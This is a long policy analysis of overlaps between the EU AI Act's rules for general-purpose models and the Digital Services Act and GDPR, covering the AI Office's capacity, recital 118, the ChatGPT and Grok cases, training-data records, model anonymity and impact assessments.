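| Shared template | Collects the facts for two authorities in one form | Agreement between both authorities |
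| Acceptance of another regulator's assessment | Lets a firm submit existing work as evidence | Consent of the authority that receives it, or a law that obliges it to accept |
| Presumption of compliance | Treats meeting one law as meeting another unless someone shows otherwise | A clause in legislation |
| Priority of the more specific law | Replaces a general duty with a specialised one | Usually a clause in legislation |
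| Amendment | Merges, changes or removes duties | A Commission proposal and the approval of Parliament and the Council |

Graux and colleagues think the first three tools are possible under current law. They suggest, for example, that the AI Office and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, could issue joint guidance and standard templates for the two impact assessments.

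Digital products that meet the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements can already be presumed to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity rules for high-risk systems. However, the two laws align only partially, and Graux and colleagues found that this leaves uncertainty. The presumption saves a firm little work if the firm still needs a lawyer to determine how far it extends.

Courts already give priority to the more specific law as a principle of interpretation, but this helps mainly when two rules conflict. If a firm can comply with both, it normally has to, unless the legislation says otherwise. For example, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers the IT security of financial firms, replaces some duties under NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive. Graux and colleagues raise the possibility of a similar exception for firms that use AI in other heavily regulated industries.

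The stronger tools save more work but do more damage if the map is wrong. If the AI Office misjudges another regulator's document, it can ask the firm for more information. But if the legislator gives priority to a law that covers only part of the risk, only another amendment can close the gap.

### What the AI Office can do without new legislation

The AI Office could publish a map itself, starting with the duties of model providers, and use it to write guidance on the evidence it accepts. It could also design its forms so that firms can copy information from forms they already complete.

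The overlap with the Digital Services Act should be the easiest to reduce, because the AI Office and the team that enforces that law belong to the same department of the Commission. According to the European Commission, the AI Office enforces the AI Act's bans and transparency rules for AI systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, and for those integrated into very large platforms or search engines. The developer in the example would therefore deal with one department about its model, its chatbot and its search engine. Böswald recommends that the two teams connect their assessments and develop a shared risk matrix.

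Zenner and Koomen report that the AI Office and the teams responsible for platforms and digital markets have struggled to coordinate on shared problems such as deepfakes, even though they are in the same department.

The AI Office needs the voluntary cooperation of authorities outside the Commission. The decision that established the office includes a recital against duplicating the work of bodies that act under sectoral law, but Graux and colleagues found no sufficiently clear procedure for avoiding such duplication. For example, the AI Office and the European Data Protection Board could both issue guidance on the quality of training data. The researchers suggest memoranda of understanding with the main bodies, including the EU's agencies for cybersecurity and medicines.

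Even willing authorities may need legislation before they can exchange documents. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, has set up a forum for regulators, the Digital Clearinghouse 2.0, which first met in January 2026. Zenner and Koomen note that the forum still lacks a legal basis, and that the Supervisor's plan would need a targeted change in legislation to let authorities share information.

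Binding another authority, or creating a presumption or a priority rule, would also require legislation, but that need not take many years. The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus in November 2025, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives 8 July 2026 as the date of the final regulation. The Commission's digital fitness check, due in early 2027, is another opportunity to pursue such changes.

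### Whether the AI Office has the staff and independence

The Commission announced in May 2024 that the AI Office would have more than 140 employees (Law Society of Ireland, *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*). Voss's *Getting serious about AI rules* put the number at about 85 by December 2024, with only around 30 implementing the AI Act. Voss wanted more than 200 people implementing it.

The office has since reached its planned size. Its two units for regulation and AI safety had 71 people in August 2026, and the Commission expected about 40 more positions there in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

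Financial supervision offers a rough comparison for the AI Office's staffing. The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority will have about 400 staff and directly supervise 40 financial groups, or ten staff per group. Zenner and Koomen expect 10 to 14 companies to need EU-level supervision for general-purpose models and related data rules, and use the same ratio to arrive at 140 staff. The AI Office has 71, or five to seven per company, and it also has to deal with smaller model providers.

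A small team of lawyers could prepare the map. Using it would require more people, because someone has to read what firms wrote for other regulators and decide whether it is good enough. They would also need the right background. Most of the AI safety unit's staff are technical specialists, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. They are well qualified to judge a security audit written for another authority, but perhaps less qualified to judge a data protection assessment.

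The office has little formal independence. It has no legal personality or protected budget, whereas the AI Act guarantees budgets for national authorities. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the leading model developers are based. Zenner and Koomen describe how the Commission delayed decisions against Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act in 2025, after American tariff threats.

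In *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel found no evidence so far that the Commission had wrongly enforced the AI Act or the two platform laws, but it considers the risk to be growing. It also notes that a failure to act is hard to prove.

Where the AI Act overlaps with other EU laws, regulators' independence matters because they must trust each other's work. EU law requires data protection authorities to be independent. They may hesitate to rely on an assessment that only the AI Office has checked if they suspect that politics influenced the check.

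### The proposal for a European digital agency

Several proposals would move enforcement from the Commission to a separate body. CERRE's *EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness* (2025) suggests a European Digital Agency that would work with national digital regulators, which could keep supervising smaller firms. CERRE is a think tank whose members include several companies that such an agency would oversee.

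Zenner and Koomen have a more detailed plan. Zenner runs Voss's parliamentary office, so he is not a neutral observer either. Their plan would begin in 2027 with a cooperation forum for regulators, modelled on a British one. During the 2028–2034 budget period, the EU would turn an existing agency that manages health and digital funding into a Digital Enforcement Agency. It would have 450 to 500 staff, most of them from the Commission, and would enforce the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It would take over cross-border data protection cases only where national enforcement had failed. The Commission would still decide which companies and models fall under the strictest rules.

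The main legal obstacle is the Meroni doctrine, named after a 1958 judgment, which prevents EU institutions from handing wide political discretion to agencies. The Court of Justice relaxed the doctrine in 2014 by allowing an agency to use discretion within precise limits and subject to judicial review. An agency that investigates firms and fines them under clear criteria could probably meet this test. Deciding how much systemic risk is acceptable would be harder to defend as a technical task.

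Bruegel supports an independent agency for the Digital Services Act but not yet for the AI Act. It argues that the AI rules are still changing too quickly, and that the Commission needs its enforcement experts when it drafts amendments. Zenner and Koomen reply that the relevant rules will have been in force for two years by the time the agency they propose starts work.

Bruegel's plan would separate the enforcers of the Digital Services Act from the AI Office. This is a drawback for firms with both a large platform and an advanced model, because those two teams most need to share assessments on such firms. Bruegel makes a similar point about the Digital Markets Act, warning that separating its enforcement from competition policy would make coordination harder and increase the risk of charging a company twice for the same infringement.

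A single agency for both laws would avoid that problem, but it would not merge the duties. The developer in the example would still have to complete two assessments with different triggers, subjects and deadlines. Under Zenner and Koomen's plan, these assessments would go to different parts of the agency, one for general-purpose models and one for online safety. Banking supervision and most cybersecurity law would remain with other authorities.

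An agency is years away. Under Article 112 of the AI Act, the Commission must evaluate the AI Office's powers and resources by August 2028 and the need for an agency by August 2029. The first review of the Code will come before either evaluation, so the AI Office will have to prepare it with its present powers and any help other authorities will give.

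## The Digital Services Act: two assessments of systemic risk

The AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA) both require some companies to assess "systemic risk". Graux and colleagues warned that very large platforms might have to do both assessments at the same time. Despite the shared term, the assessments cover different risks and rely on different evidence, so one can rarely replace the other.

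### What the DSA requires of very large services

The DSA applies to companies that transmit, store or search other people's content, such as internet providers, web hosts, online platforms and search engines. An online platform is a service that stores what users post and shares it with the public.

The strictest duties apply only to platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, or 10% of the population, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026). *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, reports that the latest designations brought the total to 28 services.

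Under Article 34, these companies must assess the systemic risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of their service and its "related systems". The article lists four kinds of risk:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, including privacy, free expression and non-discrimination;
- harm to public debate, elections and public security;
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, or people's physical and mental well-being.

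Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against these risks. A platform might change how it ranks posts or hire more moderators who speak a particular language. It must also consider how its measures affect fundamental rights, because removing too much content is itself a risk, as PPC Land's *Systemic risk* explains.

Under Article 37, an independent organisation audits the company's compliance at least once a year, at the company's expense. The company must then follow the auditor's recommendations or explain why it has not.

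### How the two assessments differ

CMPF, a research centre on media pluralism, points out that the DSA does not expressly define systemic risk. The DSA's four categories of systemic risk cover most serious harms that a large online service could cause to society. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the most capable models. A search engine that shows millions of people the wrong voting date may create a systemic risk under the DSA even if its software is twenty years old. The risk that a model could help someone build a biological weapon is a central concern of the Code, but the DSA covers it only if it counts as a risk to public security from a particular service. Large-scale manipulation falls under both laws.

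The timing differs too. A company's first DSA assessment is due four months after the Commission notifies it of its designation. It must repeat the assessment every year, and before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on the risks. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) ties its schedule to each model. Signatories run lighter evaluations throughout the model's development and a full assessment before its release. They normally update the Model Report every six months for their most capable models, and sooner if something undermines their reasons for accepting the risk.

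One product change can trigger both assessments. The Code lists giving a model access to new tools as an example of a reason to update the Model Report, and in a very large chatbot this may also be a critical new function under the DSA. A company that plans ahead could then run some tests once and use the results in both reports.

The Code also requires signatories to define measurable levels of risk, add a safety margin and continue only if they find the risk acceptable. If they don't, they must take measures such as restricting the model, delaying its release or withdrawing it. The DSA requires platforms to mitigate their risks, but not to show that the remaining risk is acceptable before they launch a service.

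The Code is much more specific than the DSA about evidence. Signatories must use state-of-the-art evaluations, which can include adversarial testing and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. They also estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, and include in the Model Report at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The DSA prescribes no particular tests. A platform must examine how its recommender system, moderation, advertising and terms of use affect the risks, and consider fake accounts and differences between regions and languages. Much of this evidence comes from observing how people use a service, so tests on an unreleased model cannot provide it.

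Outsiders also do different jobs under the two laws. According to the European Commission, the DSA's auditors check whether a company has met its legal duties, and the company sends their report to the Commission and its home country's regulator. The Code's outside evaluators test what a model can do. The signatory, not the evaluators, reviews at least once a year whether it has kept its commitments. An auditor could cite the evaluators' results, but a clean audit would be little evidence of whether a model can help with a cyberattack.

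The public usually gets more information under the DSA than under the Code. Under the DSA, companies must publish their risk assessment and audit report within three months of receiving the audit, although they may remove confidential passages. Under the Code, signatories send the Model Report to the AI Office, redacting only what national security law requires, and may not have to publish even a summary. People may therefore be able to read about the risks of a search engine but not the risks of the model inside it.

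### Recital 118 and its exception

The AI Act's legislators foresaw this overlap. Recital 118 (reproduced on ai-act-law.eu) concerns AI models and systems inside designated platforms and search engines. Because the DSA's risk rules already apply to these models and systems, the "corresponding obligations" of the AI Act "should be presumed to be fulfilled" unless significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover are found in the model.

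The presumption would save less work than it seems to. The obligations that correspond to the DSA are presumably the Article 55 duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The DSA has no equivalent of the duties to protect a model against theft and to have a copyright policy, so providers would still have to meet those in full.

The exception is also very wide. Of the four risks every signatory of the Safety and Security chapter must assess, only manipulation clearly fits within the DSA. Cyber offence and weapons might partly fall under it as threats to public security, but loss of control over a model has no obvious place there. A company has to look for these risks to know whether its model poses them, and that is much of the work the presumption was supposed to spare it.

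It is also unclear who benefits when a search engine runs on a model bought from another developer. The search engine's owner carries out the DSA assessment, which covers only the model's use in that search engine. That assessment is a poor reason to excuse the developer, which may sell the same model to thousands of other firms.

Read literally, the presumption applies to any model in a service that is subject to the DSA's risk rules, even if the company has not followed them. A court would probably require a proper assessment first, since otherwise a company could neglect its DSA duties and still have its AI Act duties waived.

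As a recital, the passage can influence how courts interpret the Act but is not binding by itself, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes. The Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a recital cannot justify departing from an act's provisions. No article of the AI Act contains the presumption, and Article 55 makes no exception for models in large platforms. A company could reasonably cite recital 118 to persuade the AI Office to accept parts of its DSA assessment as evidence, but it would have a weak case for refusing to assess its model at all.

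The Code does not give effect to the presumption. Its safety and security commitments cite recitals 110, 114 and 115 of the AI Act but not recital 118, and they never mention the DSA. Signatories must therefore complete the whole process for a model in a designated search engine, as they would for any other model with systemic risk.

When legislators amended the Act in 2026, they left recital 118 unchanged and did not move its presumption into an article. They did write a presumption into the articles for cybersecurity, where the amended Act now repeats the Cyber Resilience Act's presumption for high-risk systems.

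### The AI Office's exclusive competence

The AI Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did more to settle who supervises AI systems. Article 75 of the AI Act originally let the AI Office supervise a system if the same provider had developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. Since 27 July 2026, only the AI Office has had this power, so national authorities can no longer enforce the Act against the providers of such systems. The power also applies when one company developed the model and another in the same group developed the system.

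National authorities remain responsible for four kinds of system, even if the provider built the model itself:

- systems related to products under the safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I, such as medical devices;
- systems for critical infrastructure;
- certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions;
- systems for the administration of justice.

A bank that trains its own model and builds a credit-scoring tool on it would therefore normally still answer to its financial supervisor. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the Commission's complaints page leaves out the exception for police, border authorities and financial institutions. Someone could easily send a complaint about a bank's system to the wrong office.

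The AI Office also has exclusive competence over any AI system that is, or is integrated into, a designated platform or search engine. The four exceptions do not apply here, and it does not matter who developed the underlying model. The rule covers the system's provider and companies in the same group that use the system. An advertiser that uses a platform's AI tools still answers to its national regulator.

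This competence comes with powers to inspect business premises, accept binding commitments and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the office must say within four months whether it will.

#### Which assessment comes first

Having a single supervisor for these systems leaves open which law takes priority. In November 2025 the Commission published a report on how the DSA interacts with more than fifty other EU legal acts. MediaLaws' *Two pillars, one ecosystem* notes that the AI Act was among the acts most often associated with overlaps, and that companies and other stakeholders repeatedly asked for guidance on which rules take precedence.

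Recital 32 of the AI Omnibus gives a partial answer. For AI systems in very large services, the DSA's risk assessment, mitigation and audit are the "first point of entry". The Commission's DSA team may ask the AI Office for its opinion on any risk assessment the company has made under the AI Act. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

This sets an order for the work, but completing the DSA assessment does not create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act. It also covers only systems, so a developer must still submit a Model Report to the AI Office on the model inside the search engine.

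The same recital restricts how the two teams share information. The Commission may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. A binding article also lets the AI Office use information it collects in supervising AI systems only for the purposes of the AI Act. A company can consent to avoid repeating itself, but one under investigation has good reason to refuse, and the Commission would then have to request the same facts again. The safeguard protects companies' rights of defence, but it can create the kind of duplication that the AI Omnibus was meant to reduce. The AI Office can still read the DSA reports that companies publish.

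Both teams may also punish the same conduct. The recital requires the authorities to respect *ne bis in idem*, the principle that nobody should be punished twice for the same offence. They should also take earlier fines into account, so that the total remains proportionate.

### ChatGPT: a search engine with a chatbot attached

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

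The designation relies on ChatGPT's ability to search the web. Under the DSA, a search engine must in principle be able to search the whole web for its users, and the AI Act acknowledges that a chatbot can do this. Recital 119 of the Act (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists online search engines among the services that companies may provide using AI systems.

OpenAI reported 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, far above the DSA's threshold for designation. But as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, many conversations involve no search, and the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". They compare it to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not its private messaging.

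Whether OpenAI must assess ordinary conversations depends largely on the meaning of "related systems" in Article 34. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for including the chat function. Their reading makes practical sense, because a user may not notice whether an answer came from a website or from the model alone. If the chat function were excluded, OpenAI would have to assess the risks of bad medical advice that ChatGPT found online but not of the same advice generated without a search.

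Even on a narrow reading, OpenAI will have to examine matters that a Model Report does not have to cover. It must consider how ChatGPT selects and cites sources, and whether this makes news publishers less visible, since media pluralism is among the fundamental rights in Article 34. OpenAI has announced that it will open ChatGPT to advertisers across Europe, so its assessment must include the advertising system. It will also have to publish a database of the ads. Outside researchers will gain a right to request data for studies of systemic risk.

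So far, OpenAI has been regulated mainly under the AI Act. The Act's duties have applied to its models since August 2025, and OpenAI has signed the whole Code. The Commission's questions to the company in November 2026 about safety incidents also concerned its models. ChatGPT's search function has been subject to the DSA's general rules for search engines since 2024, but the DSA duty to assess systemic risk has not yet begun to apply.

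Recital 118 could in principle help OpenAI, because its models now run inside a designated search engine. But until OpenAI completes its first DSA assessment, the AI Office has no sensible basis for a presumption of compliance. OpenAI could then use that assessment to argue against repeating work it has already done, for example on manipulation. It would still have to test its models for risks that the DSA does not cover.

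### Grok: a platform that left out its chatbot

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users asked it to undress people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse resulted. The Commission opened its DSA investigation of X in January 2026 and had not reached a decision by 3 December.

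X was already a designated platform, so it had to assess the risks of its service every year and before adding critical functions. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. X also classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She concluded that Grok is either part of X or a related system, and that X should have assessed it either way.

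If she is right, X had a duty to assess Grok and did not fulfil it, so a gap in the law did not cause the failure. The case also shows why recital 118 should not apply automatically. On a literal reading, xAI could have claimed the presumption because of risk reports that never mentioned its chatbot.

The Code probably did little to prevent the images. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, but signing the others would have made no real difference, because the transparency and copyright chapters do not deal with such harm. The Safety and Security chapter does not list sexual images among the mandatory risks. xAI had to consider risks to fundamental rights more generally, but it could decide that the risk from such images was not systemic.

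The chapter's rules on serious incidents fit better. Signatories report serious harm to a person's mental health, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, within 15 days of learning that their model was involved. These rules could have applied to Grok if the model behind the images was one with systemic risk. But the Commission could not enforce model providers' duties until August 2026, so in January it could not use the AI Act to compel xAI to act on its model.

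It was therefore the DSA that gave the Commission a basis for investigating X while the problem was still recent, but the process was slow. Almost a year later, the Commission had neither fined X nor cleared it in this case.

Since 2 December 2026 the AI Office has been able to act more directly, under a new ban in the AI Act. The ban prohibits providers from offering a system intended to produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also prohibits them from offering a system without adequate safeguards if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, compared with 6% under the DSA. Because Grok is integrated into X, the AI Office alone enforces the ban against its provider.

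Vergnolle questions whether the EU needed new provisions or should have enforced its existing ones more vigorously. The criticism is fair for X. But the ban also covers Grok outside X and small "nudification" apps that will never have 45 million users. Stricter enforcement of the DSA's rules for very large platforms could not reach either.

### Chatbots and internal models that fall between the laws

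Articles 34, 35 and 37 of the DSA apply only to very large platforms and search engines. A chatbot that never searches the web does not fit the definition of a search engine. It is not obviously a platform either, because private conversations are not shared with the public. A function for publishing customised chatbots might change that.

Suppose a companion app with ten million European users runs on another company's model. The model's developer assesses large-scale risks from the model's capabilities. The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies to models, not systems, and signatories consider the software around a model only as far as they can reasonably foresee it. The app's maker must tell users they are talking to an AI and comply with the AI Act's bans, data protection law and consumer law. But neither the DSA nor the rules for general-purpose models require the maker to assess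 whether the app's design makes lonely teenagers dependent on it.

Legislators left part of this gap intentionally, to spare smaller services the cost of yearly assessments and audits. That choice makes more sense for a small discussion forum than for a chatbot, which can seriously harm one person without spreading anything to others.

The DSA does not cover models that a developer uses internally before release or never releases, because there is no service with users. The Code covers them in part. Signatories commit to continue developing or using a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, and their safety framework must take account of models still in development. They adopt the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model has met the Act's threshold, and give the AI Office access to it within five business days.

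The detailed evidence comes later, in the full assessment and the Model Report, which are due before a model goes on the market. A developer that uses a model only internally, to write code or train its successors, may therefore never have to submit a Model Report. The AI Office might learn something about such a model from the reports on released models, in which signatories describe in general terms how they plan to develop their models over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. The Office would have to ask the developer for anything more specific, and the developer could reply that Chapter V doesn't cover unreleased models.

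## Data protection: training data, model records and impact assessments

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can apply to a model even if the developer never releases it, because collecting web pages with names, photographs or forum posts for training already counts as processing personal data.

Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, with small exceptions such as the use of sensitive data to correct bias in AI systems. Fazlioglu (2026) points out in *EU AI Act* that the AI Act is a product safety law, while the GDPR directly protects a fundamental right. A developer can therefore document its model perfectly for the AI Office and still have trained it on data it had no right to use.

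### What the GDPR requires of a model developer

The GDPR's main duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A developer is normally the controller for the training of its own model. It must:

- have a legal basis for using the data, such as consent or a legitimate interest;
- tell people that it uses their data, for what purpose and where the data came from;
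- use no more personal data than the purpose requires;
- keep a record of its processing, including the kinds of people and data involved, who receives the data and, where possible, when it will delete them;
- carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any use of data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk;
- let people see, correct or delete their data and object to their use.

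These rights and duties have limits and exceptions. Developers must also report most data breaches within 72 hours. The maximum fine for breaking the rules on legal basis, transparency or individuals' rights is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, which is higher than the maximum for model providers under the AI Act.

Web scraping, the automated copying of web pages, makes several of these duties hard to meet. A developer cannot write to everyone whose name appears in a dataset of billions of pages. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) published draft guidance on this problem, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*. Under the draft, a developer may not have to inform people individually if that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. In that case, the GDPR requires the developer to make the information public.

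The draft also suggests ways to collect less personal data, such as setting precise criteria for what to scrape and considering synthetic (artificially generated) data. Rijo (2026) counts six such steps in *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*. The consultation ran until 30 October, so the final version may differ.

One step is to avoid sites that clearly oppose scraping, for example through a robots.txt file, which lists pages that crawlers should leave alone. The Code's Copyright chapter commits signatories to following the same files, so a single crawler setting can help with both data protection and copyright law. But the site's owner writes the file, and other people named on the site have no say in it.

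Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead GDPR authority for many large technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. The commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary process in which the regulator examines new AI products and tries to identify serious risks before the products reach the European market. A developer that takes part may explain its training data to the commission before launch and to the AI Office later.

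### Which records a developer can reuse

Signatories of the Code already describe their training data in two documents. One is the Model Documentation Form in the Transparency chapter, which marks each item as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream firms. The other is the public training-data summary. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for this summary, which is partly meant for the people whose data a developer has used, according to MLex's *AI providers get new EU template to disclose content used for training* (2025).

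The table compares these documents with what the developer needs for the GDPR.

| Subject | Model Documentation Form | Public summary | What the developer must add for the GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and model | Names, version and release dates | Names and version | Contact details for people who want to use their rights |
| Purpose | Intended or restricted uses, in about 200 words | Nothing | Why this purpose requires personal data |
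| Sources | Categories such as web crawling or user data, and about 300 words on how the developer obtained and selected the data | Main datasets and most heavily scraped websites | What people on those sites could reasonably expect |
| Amount | Number of words, images or hours of video, for example | Approximate size | How many people are affected, and what kinds of data about them |
| Filtering | About 400 words on detecting unsuitable sources | Measures against illegal content | Measures for each source, and tests of what people can extract from the model |
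| Legal basis, storage periods, transfers abroad, individuals' rights | Nothing | Nothing | Everything |

The developer can copy most of the facts, but it has to write new legal reasoning. Only one item in the form mentions personal data. There, the developer describes how it detects unsuitable sources, including illegal content and personal data whose use would be unlawful. The answer would be a good start for a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), though a data protection authority would want far more detail.

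At least for the documents that model developers write, Graux and colleagues overstate the overlap when they call the two laws' transparency and logging duties redundant. A notice to individuals must explain their rights, which neither the form nor the summary does. A woman may learn from the summary that a developer scraped a forum she uses, but not whether it kept her posts or how she can object.

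Duplication arises mainly if two authorities insist on the same facts in different formats. The Code doesn't provide a way to avoid this. The AI Office sees the form only on request and may request only items strictly necessary for tasks under the AI Act. It has no instruction to pass these items to data protection authorities, but the developer can send the form to those authorities itself.

Developers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the AI Act's documentation duties, but the GDPR has no equivalent exemption. They therefore have less documentation to reuse and may have to write these records for the data protection authority alone.

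### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. If a trained model contained no personal data, its developer could run or sell the model itself without following the GDPR, although the law would still cover the training and any personal data in users' questions.

In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the EDPB whether trained models are always anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answered that they are not. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, even though the model does not store its training data as a database does. Someone may then be able to extract the data, or receive them by accident in an answer.

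A model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, intentionally or not. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model built to imitate a particular person's voice from recordings can never be considered anonymous.

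CNIL (2026), the French data protection authority, provides a flowchart for deciding whether data protection law applies to a model. If the training data include personal data and the model is not designed to reveal them, the developer should usually attack the model to test whether people can be re-identified. If the risk of re-identification is more than insignificant for any type of personal data, data protection law applies to the model.

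The required tests depend on who has access to the model. A model that anyone can download needs to resist more kinds of attack than one that only employees can use. The EDPB lists several attacks to test, such as working out whether a person's data were in the training set or making the model repeat passages from it. Passing a test is evidence only that the model resists the attacks that the test covered.

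The standard is so strict that one memorised phone number may defeat the claim, and few large models trained on the open web are likely to meet it. The developer also has to document its case. Authorities should look for any DPIA, the advice of the company's data protection officer, the measures taken for each data source, with the source's web addresses, and the test results. If the authority cannot confirm that the measures worked, it may find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. To show that the GDPR doesn't apply to its model, a developer must therefore prepare much of the paperwork the GDPR requires.

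The evaluations in a Model Report are of limited use for data protection because they mainly test for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks. A model without those capabilities may still repeat someone's medical history. However, the same testing staff and tools could check for both problems.

The EDPB has since drafted general guidelines on anonymisation. According to *It's all 'relative'* (Chatzitheodorou, 2026), the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on the means each is reasonably likely to use to identify people. If authorities apply this approach to models, a firm that can only query a well-filtered model may have a stronger case for treating it as anonymous than the developer that holds the parameters.

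### When legitimate interest can justify training

Developers that scrape the web cannot realistically ask everyone for consent, so they usually rely on legitimate interest. The EDPB accepts this basis in principle but requires the developer to pass a three-step test.

The developer must have an interest that is lawful, clearly described and real rather than speculative. Building a chatbot to assist users or improving fraud detection can qualify.

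The personal data must also be necessary for the training. If a model trained without them would achieve the purpose just as well, the developer cannot use them. A developer that needs some personal data may not collect more than the purpose requires.

Finally, the developer weighs its interest against the interests and rights of the people concerned. The outcome depends largely on what those people could reasonably expect. Someone who writes a public blog may be less surprised by scraping than someone who posted in a small support group. A sentence in the developer's privacy policy is not enough to create an expectation, and people whose data were scraped may never have dealt with the developer.

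If the balance goes against the developer, extra safeguards may change the outcome. The developer could replace names and email addresses with invented ones, or wait between collecting the data and training on them so that people have time to object. It could also offer an unconditional opt-out, whereas the GDPR's ordinary right to object lets a company continue if it has compelling grounds. Measures the law already requires do not count as extra safeguards.

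In *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues at the law firm Bird & Bird welcomed the opinion's confirmation that legitimate interest is available, but found the opinion less practical than companies had hoped. Their complaint is fair, because the opinion gives no example of a large model that would pass, and two authorities could apply it faithfully and still disagree.

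### Unlawful training and the firms that buy the model

An authority can fine a developer that trained a model unlawfully, or order it to delete some or all of the dataset or, where proportionate, the model itself. The EDPB distinguishes between models that still contain personal data and models that have become anonymous. If the developer can show that running the model no longer involves personal data, the unlawful training should not affect its later use. This gives developers a good reason to anonymise their models, but it may also let a company profit from data it should never have collected.

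A downstream firm that uses a model containing personal data has to check how the developer made it. The EDPB expects an appropriate assessment that considers, for example, where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. The check should be more thorough if the firm's use is risky.

The Code gives downstream firms little help with this. On the form, the items meant for them cover the broad categories of data sources and how the developer processed the data. The items on how the developer obtained the data, and how it detected personal data it could not lawfully use, are only for authorities. The Code does not oblige signatories to help with laws other than the AI Act, so a bank that needs this information for the GDPR will have to negotiate for it in its contract. If developers shared those two items with downstream firms, many of the firms would not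 need to send their own questionnaires.

Graux and colleagues found it unclear how companies should handle individuals' requests to see, correct or erase personal data that have become part of a model. Deleting a record from the training set does not remove what the model has already learned from it. The EDPB suggests letting people report that a model has repeated their data, so that the developer can try to make the model "unlearn" them.

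### The two impact assessments

The most commonly cited duplication, between the DPIA and the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment, has little to do with the Code, because the fundamental rights assessment is required of organisations that use high-risk AI systems, not of model providers. A signatory to the Code would need to carry out a fundamental rights assessment only if it also used such a system in a situation covered by Article 27 of the Act.

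Article 27 applies to public bodies and to private firms that provide public services, for most kinds of high-risk system. It also applies to any organisation that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private company that sorts job applications with AI does not have to carry out this assessment, although it will probably need a DPIA.

A bank with an AI credit-scoring tool would normally need both. In the DPIA it describes how it uses personal data, why this is necessary and proportionate, what the risks are and how it will reduce them. In the fundamental rights assessment it describes:

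- the process in which it will use the tool, for how long and how often;
- the groups of people likely to be affected and the specific harms they may suffer;
- how staff will oversee the tool;
- what the bank will do if the harms occur, including how it will handle complaints.

Much of the description and some of the risk analysis would be the same. The bank might add a plan for how staff can overrule the tool, or an analysis of the people the tool excludes because it lacks data on them.

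Under Article 27(4), if the DPIA already meets one of the duties in Article 27, the fundamental rights assessment "shall complement" the DPIA. This is best read as letting the bank keep its DPIA and write only what is missing. The bank must still meet the other duties in Article 27, and a DPIA does not prove that it has considered every fundamental right.

The two assessments also go to different authorities. The bank must report the results of the fundamental rights assessment to the authority that supervises its AI system, which for a bank is normally the financial supervisor. It consults the data protection authority about a DPIA only if a high risk remains after its safeguards. Article 27(4) reduces how much the bank has to write, but the bank must still deal with both regulators when both duties apply.

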